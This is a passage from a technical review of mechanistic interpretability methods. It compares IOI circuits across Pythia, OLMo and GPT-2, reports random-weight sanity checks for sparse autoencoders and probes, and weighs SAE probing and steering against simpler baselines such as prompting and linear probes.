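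In GPT-2 small, previous-token heads act early in the IOI circuit, and the name movers depend on them indirectly. Removing an early component can do more damage than removing a later one that has backups, so a large effect from previous-token heads doesn't show that Pythia does IOI in an unusual way. OLMo did slightly better without its previous-token heads, which is stronger evidence of a real difference. It apparently either doesn't need that step or gets the same information another way.

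Xu tested one training run of each model, so the differences between families could partly be due to the seed. The six small models in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* show that changing only the seed can move the important heads from the first layer to the last. Xu acknowledges that these three runs can't show whether the most important type of head would also change with the seed.

### The other tasks, and larger models

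On Greater-Than, all three models were right 99.6% of the time, but they differed in how much they relied on a few heads. Xu removed the five heads in each model that attended most strongly from the last position to the starting year. Accuracy fell by 69 points in Pythia, 5 in OLMoE and 1 in OLMo. Removing OLMo's heads did reduce the gap between the scores of valid and invalid years, from about 5.0 to about 3.0, but that was still enough for the model to almost always choose a valid year.

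OLMo and OLMoE matched more closely on a task whose prompt states where two people live and then asks about one of them. Removing the previous-token heads did the most damage in both models, lowering accuracy by 32 points in OLMo and 38 in OLMoE. Xu's headline claim is that no two of the twelve combinations of task and model share both the same main type of head and the same effect size. This claim depends on treating 32 and 38 points as different.

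Xu also proposes that mixture-of-experts models generally build such tasks on previous-token heads, because these heads mattered most in OLMoE on three of the four tasks. The evidence is thin because it comes from a single mixture-of-experts model, and on Greater-Than the previous-token heads barely came first. Removing eight of them lowered accuracy by 6.0 points (30 of the 500 prompts), while removing the five task-specific heads lowered it by 4.6 points (23 prompts). Measured by the gap in scores, the task-specific heads mattered more.

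The differences between families in *Architecture, Not Scale* are just as hard to trace to a single cause. A convincing comparison would need several seeds of each design, all trained on the same data.

Before these studies, the main question about larger models was whether circuit analysis would work on them at all. In 2023, Tom Lieberum and colleagues at DeepMind studied how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Using activation patching and related techniques, they traced this behaviour to a small set of heads and MLPs. They found that some heads partly track an option's place in the list, but this only partially explained their behaviour once the letters were randomized. Xu cites this work as evidence that models use different heads for the same task. Because it covers only one model, it is better evidence that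 the methods can be applied at that size than that circuits do or don't carry over to other models.

### Which claims about GPT-2 small have carried over

The table compares several claims about GPT-2 small with results in other models. "Not tested" means none of the comparisons by Tigges and colleagues, Trott, Rivière and Trott, or Xu tested the claim.

| Claim about GPT-2 small | Pythia | OLMo 1B and OLMoE |
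|---|---|---|
| It has previous-token and induction heads | Holds | Holds |
| S-inhibition heads help the model choose the right name | Holds from 160M to 2.8B | Holds, though in OLMoE mainly for the logit difference |
| Name movers copy the right name to the output | Holds from 160M to 2.8B | Supported by attention and ablation in OLMoE, uncertain in OLMo |
| S-inhibition heads use the position of the repeated name | Holds | Not tested |
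| Copy suppression heads lower the right name's score | Fails: they lower the wrong name's | Not tested |
| Backup heads take over when name movers fail | Not tested | Not tested |
| A circuit of 26 heads reproduces 87% of the logit difference | Not tested | Not tested |

Xu found three to six induction heads in every model tested and reports that they are necessary in each model for continuing a repeated sequence. The evidence is weaker for the three larger models, which could hardly do this on Xu's random tokens even when intact, with an accuracy of 4.1% in Pythia 1B, 1.0% in OLMo and 4.8% in OLMoE. In OLMo, the ablation could therefore remove only about 20 correct answers out of 2,000. The result is clearer in the model with 124 million parameters. Removing six heads, three of them induction heads, cut its accuracy from 16.1% to 0.9%, while removing random heads from the same layers left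 it at 10.6%.

Xu writes that GPT-2 small can't do IOI, preferring the right name on only 57% of prompts, but Wang and colleagues measured 99.3%. Xu probably tested a different model. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu's "GPT-2 124M" is a copy trained on a newer collection of web text with nanoGPT, a public program for training such models. If the IOI result comes from that copy, GPT-2 small's size and design aren't enough to produce the behaviour, let alone the circuit.

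Researchers can therefore use GPT-2 small's circuits as a guide to the kinds of heads to look for in other models, but they can't use its list of heads or edges to score a method on those models. They also don't know how much of that list is specific to OpenAI's one training run. They could test this directly on the five copies of GPT-2 small that another group trained from different seeds. If most of the copies have a close counterpart to the 26-head circuit, a method that finds the circuit has found something typical of such models. Otherwise, the method may still be right about GPT-2 small, but its score is little evidence of what it would find in another copy.

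## Controls with untrained networks and random features

The comparisons between seeds and model families used only trained models, so they do not show what a method would return from a network that has learned nothing. To test this, researchers replace a network's weights with random numbers and rerun the whole analysis. If the analysis still produces a convincing explanation, a similar explanation of the trained network is weak evidence of what that network learned.

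### Explanations of networks with random weights

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where activity seemed to predict the emotional situations. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for those that would pass by chance.

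The paper gets a similar result from a copy of BERT with random weights. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some components of the activations correlated with whether a sentence was positive or negative, and a probe predicted sentiment better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests should remove the correlations. The probe's success is harder to dismiss, because a sentence's words reveal its sentiment and a random network preserves some information about the words.

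A saliency map is meant to mark the parts of an input, such as the pixels of an image, that matter most to a model's prediction. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues randomized models' weights and found that the maps could still look plausible. A map that traces the outline of a bird, for example, may reflect the edges in the picture rather than anything the model learned about birds.

The other check is for probes, which can be powerful enough to learn a task themselves. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks, which keep the network but give each word an arbitrary label, so a probe can succeed only by memorizing the labels. If a hypothetical probe identified parts of speech with 97% accuracy and arbitrary labels with 92%, most of its success could come from memorization.

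### Sparse autoencoders on randomized Pythia models

SAEs are supposed to break a model's activations into features that people can understand. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether the usual scores for SAEs can tell a trained model from a random one. They presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They trained SAEs on five versions of Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters:

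- the ordinary trained model;
- a model with random weights throughout, drawn so that each weight matrix kept the mean and variance it has in the trained model;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output) left in place;
- Pythia's own checkpoint from before training;
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word gets a different vector every time.

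The last version should contain nothing to explain, so it serves as a chance baseline. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the activation vector had dimensions, with 32 active at a time.

No one can read through so many features, so a language model does it. This procedure is called automatic interpretability, and the version that Heap and colleagues mainly used works like this:

1. Collect passages in which a feature is strongly active.
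2. Ask a language model, here Llama-3.1 70B, to describe what the active tokens have in common.
3. Mark tokens in a set of passages, correctly in some (the feature is active there) and wrongly in others.
4. Give the language model the description and ask which passages have the right marks. The score is the AUROC of its answers, so guessing gives 0.5.

They scored 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained model and the three randomized ones overlapped, while the noise version stayed near chance. The randomized models were also closer to the trained one than to the noise version on measures of how well the SAE reconstructs the activations. In the smallest models, the randomized versions scored relatively low, but the gap between them and the trained versions narrowed as the models grew. The pattern held when they trained some of the SAEs on ten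 times as much text.

The interpretability score also did not distinguish good SAEs from bad ones. For Pythia-1B, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs with only twice as many features as dimensions and four features active at a time. These SAEs reconstructed the activations clearly worse than the larger SAEs did, but their interpretability scores were similar.

### What a random network's features are like

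The features of trained and random models do differ. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t),

where p(t) is the share of the feature's total activity that falls on token t. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to four tokens has an entropy of 2. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In randomized models it was usually lower and didn't rise in this way, because most features responded to one token or a few.

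In a fully randomized Pythia-6.9B, for example, one feature responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but was automatically and wrongly described as marking people or bodies with authority over something. A feature in the trained model responded to both "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development. Some features in the trained model were as simple as those in the randomized model, but only the trained model had accurately described features that were active on many different tokens.

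Random networks have describable features because they preserve structure in the text. Suppose that an input vector is x = Dz, where z is a long list of mostly zeros (one entry might stand for the word "small") and each column of D is the direction that represents one entry. A random layer that multiplies x by a matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z.

Only the directions are new and the list z is unchanged, so an SAE can still recover the feature for "small". This argument doesn't cover the non-linear steps in real layers. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found that a random MLP may even increase the sparse structure. After they passed ready-made word vectors through one, SAEs could explain more of the variance with equally sparse features. They leave open how much each effect contributes in a full transformer.

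This account fits two earlier studies in which the control did separate trained from random models. In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues found that automatic interpretability scores distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. In 2024, Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess is different because its useful concepts, such as a knight fork, needn't be rare in the input. In text, many concepts are tied to rare words, so a random network can represent them with little or no help from training.

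### Random parts inside the SAE

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and put the random numbers into the SAE. Their control tests whether an SAE has to learn its features to score well. An SAE has two halves. The encoder determines how active each feature is, and the decoder rebuilds the activation vector from the features' directions:

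x ≈ b + Σ zⱼdⱼ,

where zⱼ is the activity of feature j, dⱼ is its direction and b is a constant.

The first test used artificial data, for which the right answer was known. Each data point was the sum of about 20 directions from a set of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. The four types of SAE trained on this data each had 3,200 features with about 20 active at a time, the same numbers used to generate the data.

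When every true feature was equally common, three of the four types of sparse autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, one of the three, learned a direction with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to the true one for only 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them. TopK fixes the number of active features for each input, while BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch.

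In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one data point in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. With these frequencies, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all activity, so an SAE can explain much of the data by learning only those. This second result is therefore weaker evidence against SAEs than the first, where every feature mattered equally.

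Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs with 73,728 features on layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B, along with three restricted versions:

- In the Frozen Decoder, the directions keep their random starting values, and the SAE learns only when to use them.
- In the Frozen Encoder, the weights that determine which inputs activate a feature stay random. The SAE learns the activation thresholds and the directions.
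- In the Soft-Frozen Decoder, the directions start at random and can turn, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with where they started, which allows a turn of about 37 degrees.

They report that these restricted SAEs match fully trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. Interpretability measures how accurately a language model predicts, from a feature's description, whether the feature is active in a passage. Sparse probing measures how well the single most informative feature predicts a property such as a text's sentiment or language. Guessing scores 0.5 on both. Causal editing is the RAVEL task, also used in MIB, in which the experimenter tries to change one attribute of a city without changing the others.

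The table gives averages over three runs for BatchTopK. The Frozen Decoder's directions come from a random distribution with the same covariance as the model's real activations.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
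| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single restricted SAE matches the trained one on every metric. The headline figures use the best of the three for each metric, with the Frozen Decoder for probing and the Soft-Frozen Decoder for editing. Across three layers in two models and two types of SAE, the trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three runs each, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the trained and restricted SAEs perform equally well.

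The Soft-Frozen Decoder is also far from random. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a direction kept within 37 degrees of its random start has essentially no chance of reaching a cosine similarity of 0.8 with a given true feature. But it can still reach about 0.6 with any feature, whereas two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the decoder has plenty of room to learn. Editing depends partly on this freedom to turn, but probing hardly depends on it. When they required each direction to keep a similarity of at least 0.95 to its random start, which allows a similarity of only about 0.31 with any feature, editing fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and probing from 0.66 to 0.64.

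The editing scores at the other two layers are weak evidence about either kind of SAE. The trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53, and the restricted ones between 0.48 and 0.52. An edit that does nothing gets about 0.5, because the score averages success at changing the target attribute with success at preserving the rest. One restricted SAE explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485.

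The case against sparse probing is stronger. With JumpReLU, another type of SAE, directions drawn uniformly at random scored 0.70, the same as the trained SAE, though in a later layer the trained SAE scored 0.81 and the random directions 0.73. The test picks the best of 73,728 features for each concept, and a random collection that large will usually contain one that correlates with the concept. The interpretability score is more sensitive to mostly random patterns of activity, since only about 30% of the Frozen Encoder's features scored above 0.7.

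### Whether the fault lies with the score or the method

Equal scores for random and trained networks don't imply that the trained network's features are meaningless. A random network contains a feature that responds to "small", and an accurate description of that feature deserves a high score. But the score isn't evidence that the network learned the feature.

Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may capture more from trained transformers than from random ones. Their paper was first titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, but its later title refers to the metrics. Korznikov and colleagues also present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs. They are less careful about TopK, whose success on artificial data they suggest was a product of the simple setup, because frozen TopK SAEs score nearly as well as trained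 ones on Gemma-2. But TopK may still have found the true features in Gemma-2 if these scores can't show whether an SAE has done so.

A comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* summarizes replies to Heap and colleagues by Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and others, who accepted the results but thought they were partly due to the automatic procedure for describing features. This account is second-hand, but the Pythia-1B SAEs support the explanation, since the procedure gave similar scores to SAEs of very different quality. The commenter also criticizes SAEs themselves, saying they may learn the features of the data instead of the model's.

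In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard set of SAE metrics and the source of Korznikov and colleagues' probing test. Chanin rescored the same SAE with different seeds, compared scores with known answers on artificial data, and checked whether the metrics could distinguish SAEs at different stages of training. Two metrics failed more than one of these checks, and Chanin advises against using them. The others were noisier and worse at distinguishing SAEs than researchers had assumed. A metric with these weaknesses could give similar scores to a trained and a frozen SAE even if one were much better.

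Some later results favour SAEs but address different doubts. Many SAEs contain features that are active on more than 10% of tokens, or even more than half, and researchers suspected that these were by-products of SAE training. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues that they reflect real computations, such as keeping track of a token's position. In *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), researchers retrained their SAEs from three random starts and got nearly identical overall results, although the individual features differed. This supports using SAEs to describe a model's representations as a whole. A random-network control is still needed, because SAEs could just as consistently pick up structure that comes from the text.

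A causal test can also include a control. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* applies SAEs to a small network that forecasts the implied volatility of a stock-market fund. In the usual analysis, five families of concepts recurred across seeds. The researchers then patched single features and compared the effects with those of patching random features from the same SAE. Only one family had a larger effect than the random features, by a factor of 4.49. Probes could still read several of the other concepts from the SAE, so the network apparently encoded them without relying on them much. This result supports the method more than a high interpretability score would, because at least one concept passed a test that the others failed. The evidence comes from one small network that does not process language.

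### Fitting an algorithm to any network

Sufficiently flexible causal tests can also produce explanations of random networks. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the best method in MIB's concept track, tests a hypothesized algorithm by swapping the value of one of its variables between prompts. To find where the model stores that variable, DAS uses a linear map, in effect a rotation of the activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the map can be arbitrarily complex.

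Sutter and colleagues proved that a perfect map then exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that does the task, under some further assumptions. The main ones are that no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, and that for each possible answer, every layer has some activations that would produce it. Roughly, the map can then identify the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and write in activations that give that answer. They describe this as an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, or that it would work on new inputs.

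The theorem covers only networks that do the task, but the experiments also included networks that can't. They used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and tested a simple hypothesis about IOI, that the model records whether the first or the second of the two names appears again as the giver. With non-linear maps, swaps produced the predicted answer 100% of the time on held-out prompts in models with random weights, which can't do IOI. The map must have made the comparison itself, since it could read the names and their order from the activations.

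The linear map didn't have this problem. In Pythia-410M, it came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and its score rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy. The results therefore don't discredit ordinary DAS, but they show that its findings depend on the assumption that models store variables linearly. A linear search could miss a variable stored in some other way.

The control matters most when researchers drop that assumption, as one team did in the 2025 shared task. If a non-linear map scores 95% on a trained model and 94% on a random one, we learn almost nothing about the trained model. In practice, even a flexible map doesn't fit everything. On a task about whether pairs of vectors are equal, one hypothesis stayed at about 50% with every map Sutter and colleagues tried, probably because the maps weren't powerful enough.

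### A significance test against random networks

A single random network could score unusually high or low, so *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a test that uses many. The researcher applies the same method to B randomized networks and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1).

Suppose a probe reaches 80% accuracy on the trained network, and the researcher compares this result with those from 99 random networks. If none of them reaches 80%, then p = (1 + 0)/(99 + 1) = 0.01. If four do, p = 5/100 = 0.05, and if 30 do, p = 31/100 = 0.31. Adding 1 counts the trained network as one of the 100, which keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen significance level.

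With B random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 99 networks cannot give a p-value below 0.01. Testing several layers requires more networks if the significance threshold is divided by the number of layers. For 12 layers, the usual 5% threshold becomes about 0.4%, which requires at least 239 random networks.

The paper applies the test to three kinds of probe, with 100 random networks for each. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than chance at every layer of BERT, but not significantly better than the random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than the random networks only in the middle layers. The third kind of probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160M. Here the random networks kept the trained embeddings, which alone explained about 45% of the variance. Random layers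 reduced this to about 38% by the end of the model, while the final trained layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the random ones.

These results mean that much of what a probe finds in BERT was already available from the words, not that most of its layers lack information about sentiment or grammar. Comparing a probe with guessing can't measure how much the trained layers add, which is the relevant quantity.

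*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls passing such a test "a low bar". A small p-value rules out only one alternative, that a random network would do as well. Training changes many things in a network, and almost any of them could raise a score. A probe could score higher on the trained model than on every random network by reading information that the trained model never uses. Two incompatible explanations could also both pass, since random networks might fit neither. Méloux's team studied small networks exhaustively and found several valid circuits for one network, and a comparison with random weights would not have shown which to prefer.

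The test is also harder to apply to circuits, because an untrained model scores almost the same as its empty circuit. Faithfulness divides by this small difference, so it can be high for a circuit that doesn't do the task. Comparing raw logit differences avoids the division, but nearly any circuit from a trained model would then score higher than one from an untrained model.

A partly trained model makes a stricter control, because it has learned a lot about language but not the task in question. Pythia's public checkpoints make this easy to try. Pythia-410M begins to do IOI only around step 3,000, so a method for finding how the model does IOI should fail on earlier checkpoints. Sutter and colleagues' most flexible map scored almost perfectly at every checkpoint they tested.

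## Comparison with simpler methods

A method can beat chance and still do worse than a much simpler one. For example, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether SAE features can detect a concept in a text. The features had an average AUROC of 0.695, above the 0.5 expected from guessing, but a classifier that only counted the words in the text scored 0.914. SAEs did worse than simpler methods in several such comparisons in 2025, and defenders of SAEs have since replied to them.

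### Steering and detecting concepts

AxBench tests two uses of a model's activations, steering and detection. Steering changes the activations while the model writes so that a chosen concept appears in its answer. Detection uses the activations to tell whether a text contains the concept. Wu and colleagues studied two layers in each of the instruction-trained Gemma-2 2B and 9B models. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from the public labels of Gemma Scope's SAE features. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses containing it, and the Gemma model supplied 72 ordinary responses without it. Each set of 144 examples cost less than one cent.

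The simplest method that uses the examples is difference of means:

w = (mean activation with the concept) − (mean activation without it).

The experimenter detects the concept by taking the dot product of an activation vector h and the direction w, and steers by replacing h with h + αw, where α sets the strength. Steering with an SAE feature works the same way, but the feature's direction comes from training without labels. Wu and colleagues also introduced ReFT-r1, which trains one direction for both detection and steering. They compared these methods with prompting and with LoRA and LoReFT, two fine-tuning methods that train few parameters. For steering by prompting, they had GPT-4o-mini write an instruction telling the Gemma model to include the concept. For detection, they asked GPT-4o-mini whether the concept was present.

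The table gives averages over the four layers.

| Method | Uses the labelled examples | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | No | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (LoReFT) | Yes | – | 0.741 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | Yes | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Yes | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | Yes | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching public label | No | 0.695 | 0.165 |
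| SAE feature chosen with the examples | Yes | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | Yes | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | Yes | 0.914 | – |

For the steering score, GPT-4o-mini gives each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so a single zero makes it zero. In one example, the concept was enjoyable experiences and the instruction was to explain natural selection. The prompted model's answer received 1, 2 and 2, which gives 3 / (1/1 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 1.5. The model steered with an SAE feature described natural selection as a successful event with enthusiastic participants. Its answer received 1, 1 and 2, which gives 1.2.

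Any answer without a zero scores at least 1, so an average of 0.165 means that steering with SAE features produced an acceptable answer at most about one time in six. Prompting must have done so at least 44% of the time, because no answer can score more than 2.

Wu and colleagues tuned steering strength the same way for every method. For each concept, they chose from 14 values using five instructions, then tested the choice on five others. They tuned other settings less evenly. They chose the probe's training settings for detecting concepts, so it might have steered somewhat better with settings chosen for steering. They used the SAEs as released, and DeepMind had trained those for the 2B model on the version without instruction training. They also tried another common way of steering with SAEs, fixing the feature's activity at a set value, but it roughly halved the score.

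The detection scores are probably too high for every method that uses the labelled examples. GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts with the concept and Gemma wrote most of those without it, so a classifier could succeed partly by recognizing which model wrote the text. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that methods based on word counts exploit such patterns. They replaced only some of the ordinary test cases with harder ones, in which GPT-4o-mini used a related word in a different sense.

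Using the examples to choose the feature raised the SAE's detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so inaccurate public labels were a large part of the problem, as Wu and colleagues accept. The same change did not improve steering. The linear probe also detected concepts almost as well as any method but steered worse than SAE features did, so a direction that is good for detecting a concept is apparently not always good for controlling it.

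Prompting also gained the most from a larger model. Its steering score rose from about 0.71 in the 2B model to 1.07 in the 9B model, while ReFT-r1's score fell from 0.57 to 0.52. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones generally follow instructions better, so prompting's lead may well be wider today.

### Probes with scarce or unreliable data

An ordinary probe works well when it has plenty of clean examples, so SAEs have little room to improve on it. With few or unreliable examples, a probe that weighs thousands of activation dimensions could pick up accidental patterns that a probe restricted to a few meaningful SAE features might avoid. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this idea in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They used Gemma-2 9B and repeated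 the main experiments on Llama-3.1 8B.

Each SAE probe was a logistic regression trained on the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the two classes. The competing methods, which used the raw activations, were logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks, with ten settings tried for each.

Kantamneni and colleagues then asked whether a researcher who already has the five ordinary methods would gain by adding SAE probes. For each task, the researcher picks the method that does best on validation data and uses it on the test data. This avoids the common error of trying many SAEs and reporting the one with the best test score.

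With up to 1,024 balanced examples, the selection procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The harder conditions were:

- **Scarce data:** between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- **Imbalanced data:** between 5% and 95% of the examples in one class.
- **Wrong labels:** up to half of the labels flipped at random.
- **Shifted data:** eight tasks in which the test prompts differed from the training prompts, for example by being in another language.

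Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement in any of the settings they tested. For wrong labels and shifted data, validation scores would have been misleading, so they compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression, which did better on average in both cases.

One feature shows why the shifted data caused problems. It detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English sentences but only 0.64 in their French translations. The feature was inactive on the French phrase, so its label, which mentions living rooms and parlours, was broader than what the feature detected.

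The selection rules may have hurt the SAE probes slightly. With very few examples, several methods often had perfect validation scores, and ties went to the SAE probe even if another method would have done better on the test. But Kantamneni and colleagues also used test scores when deciding which SAEs to include, which favoured SAEs. When they compared the best SAE probe with the best ordinary method without the selection procedure, the SAE probes still did worse.

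Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar result in 2025 on a task closer to practical use. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. According to notes on the report, the prompts contained jailbreaks (wording meant to get round a model's safety training), and the test on unfamiliar prompts used new jailbreaks. Ordinary linear probes performed nearly perfectly, and SAE probes did worse. In response, the team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

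This result is evidence against SAEs on only one task, where ordinary probes scored nearly perfectly and left almost no room for improvement. It also isn't fully independent of the other probing study, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. However, the DeepMind team had released Gemma Scope and had good reason to hope that SAEs would outperform the probes.

### An apparent gain that disappeared

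In 2024, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on a synthetic dataset about biological weapons. Their probes used every token in the prompt, while Kantamneni and colleagues' main experiments used only the last token. To see whether this explained the disagreement, Kantamneni and colleagues ran a further comparison on a random selection of their tasks. Their results for detecting hate speech show what happened:

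1. With only the last token, logistic regression on raw activations had an AUROC of 0.72 and the SAE probe 0.67.
2. Combining each feature's activity across all the tokens raised the SAE probe to 0.79. Compared with the same logistic regression, it now appeared to be 0.07 better.
3. An ordinary probe that could also use all the tokens scored 0.81, and the SAE's advantage was gone.

The advantage in the second step came from the extra tokens. A word that marks a sentence as hateful can appear anywhere in it, and the last token's activations may contain little information about that word.

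The ordinary probe in the third step needs only two learned vectors, q and v:

score = Σ aₜ (xₜ · v), where aₜ = exp(xₜ · q) / Σₛ exp(xₛ · q).

Here xₜ is the activation at token t. The vector v measures how strongly each token indicates the property, and q determines how much each token counts. If one word in a sentence is decisive, training can set q to give that word most of the weight. Bricken and colleagues had also used all the tokens in their ordinary probe, but they combined them by taking the largest value of each activation dimension across tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this works poorly, probably because single activation dimensions seldom have a meaning of their own.

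The SAE probe won on 2.2% of the tasks in this comparison when both methods used the last token, and on 19.6% when only the SAE probe could use every token. When both could choose between the last token and all the tokens, it won on 8.7%. These percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 tasks. The paper mentions 60 tasks, so it may have left out ties. The counts are small, but more than half of the SAE probe's apparent wins disappeared when the ordinary probe could also use every token.

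A later study by Jack Gallifant and colleagues has the same weakness. They reported that SAE probes outperformed ordinary probes on safety-related datasets, but their SAE probes used many tokens and the ordinary probes used only one. They also converted each feature's activity to 0 or 1, which made results worse when Kantamneni and colleagues tried it.

In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels write that promising results for SAEs repeatedly misled them at first, and that the improvements vanished once they had worked hard on a simple method. They had wanted SAEs to win, and an earlier post of theirs had been more favourable. Their experience suggests that a new method's advantage is often overstated when its developers have spent far more time improving it than improving the baseline.

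### Whether better features close the gap

Newer types of SAE have not yet changed the probing results. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight types released between October 2023 and December 2024 on Gemma-2 2B. The later ones did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

On steering, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench tested SAEs with the wrong features and labels. They used Gemma-2 9B and looked for better labels in posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, whose users tag each post with its topics. Their procedure was:

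1. Treat an SAE feature as a detector that reports a topic when it is active on more than a certain share of a post's tokens.
2. Measure how well each feature's reports match each tag, ignoring tags with too few posts.
3. Remove features that seem to have little effect on the model's output.
4. Keep the 50 best pairs of a feature and a tag in each forum.

They then steered with each feature and scored the answers by AxBench's rules. Scores varied by forum, but for several forums they were about as high as the LoRA score that Wu and colleagues reported for this model, roughly 0.6. Prompting still scored higher. Jørgensen and Hansen developed the procedure on one layer, and it also gave good results on a second, held-out layer. They also repeated the original test using 100 random features with public labels and got scores close to those in AxBench, so their setup wasn't simply more generous.

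These results show that some SAE features steer much better than the AxBench average. They are weaker evidence that SAEs now match fine-tuning, because Jørgensen and Hansen didn't train LoRA on their own concepts and instead used its score on the AxBench concepts. Their tags, such as "baseball", are simpler than many AxBench labels. Prompting also scored higher on these tags, so LoRA might have scored higher on them too.

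Jørgensen and Hansen's choice of concepts also favours SAEs, because they kept only tags for which the SAE had a well-matched feature. Wu and colleagues instead steered towards 500 concepts drawn at random. Someone who wants to steer a model usually has a concept in mind and can't swap it for one that suits the SAE. Fine-tuning can be run on any concept with a few dozen examples.

They also tuned steering more carefully. They chose the strength for each feature from 20 values, using 15 instructions at a time instead of the five Wu and colleagues had used. They gave no extra attention to fine-tuning or prompting. This is the reverse of the usual complaint about weak baselines, but the remedy is the same. Each method should get a similar amount of tuning on the same concepts.

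Jørgensen and Hansen consider prompting a somewhat unfair comparison, because developers train models specifically to follow instructions. This objection doesn't help the claim that SAEs are a practical means of control, since users care only about what works. It is more reasonable if steering is meant to check a feature's label. When strengthening a supposed baseball feature makes the model write about baseball, this is causal evidence for the label, which a prompt could never provide. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering a form of "controlled damage" and see its main value in research.

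### Finding concepts that nobody has labelled

All these comparisons begin with a known concept. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that this explains the negative results. They think SAEs may be less effective for acting on known concepts but are especially powerful for discovering unknown ones. They propose using SAEs to audit models and in the social and health sciences, where researchers may want to know what distinguishes two sets of texts before they have a hypothesis.

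The argument holds for supervised probes, which need labelled examples and so can't be used to find a concept that nobody has thought to label. It also fits MIB, where SAE features did no better than neurons at locating variables chosen in advance. But separating past successes from past failures doesn't show that SAEs discover more than other methods would.

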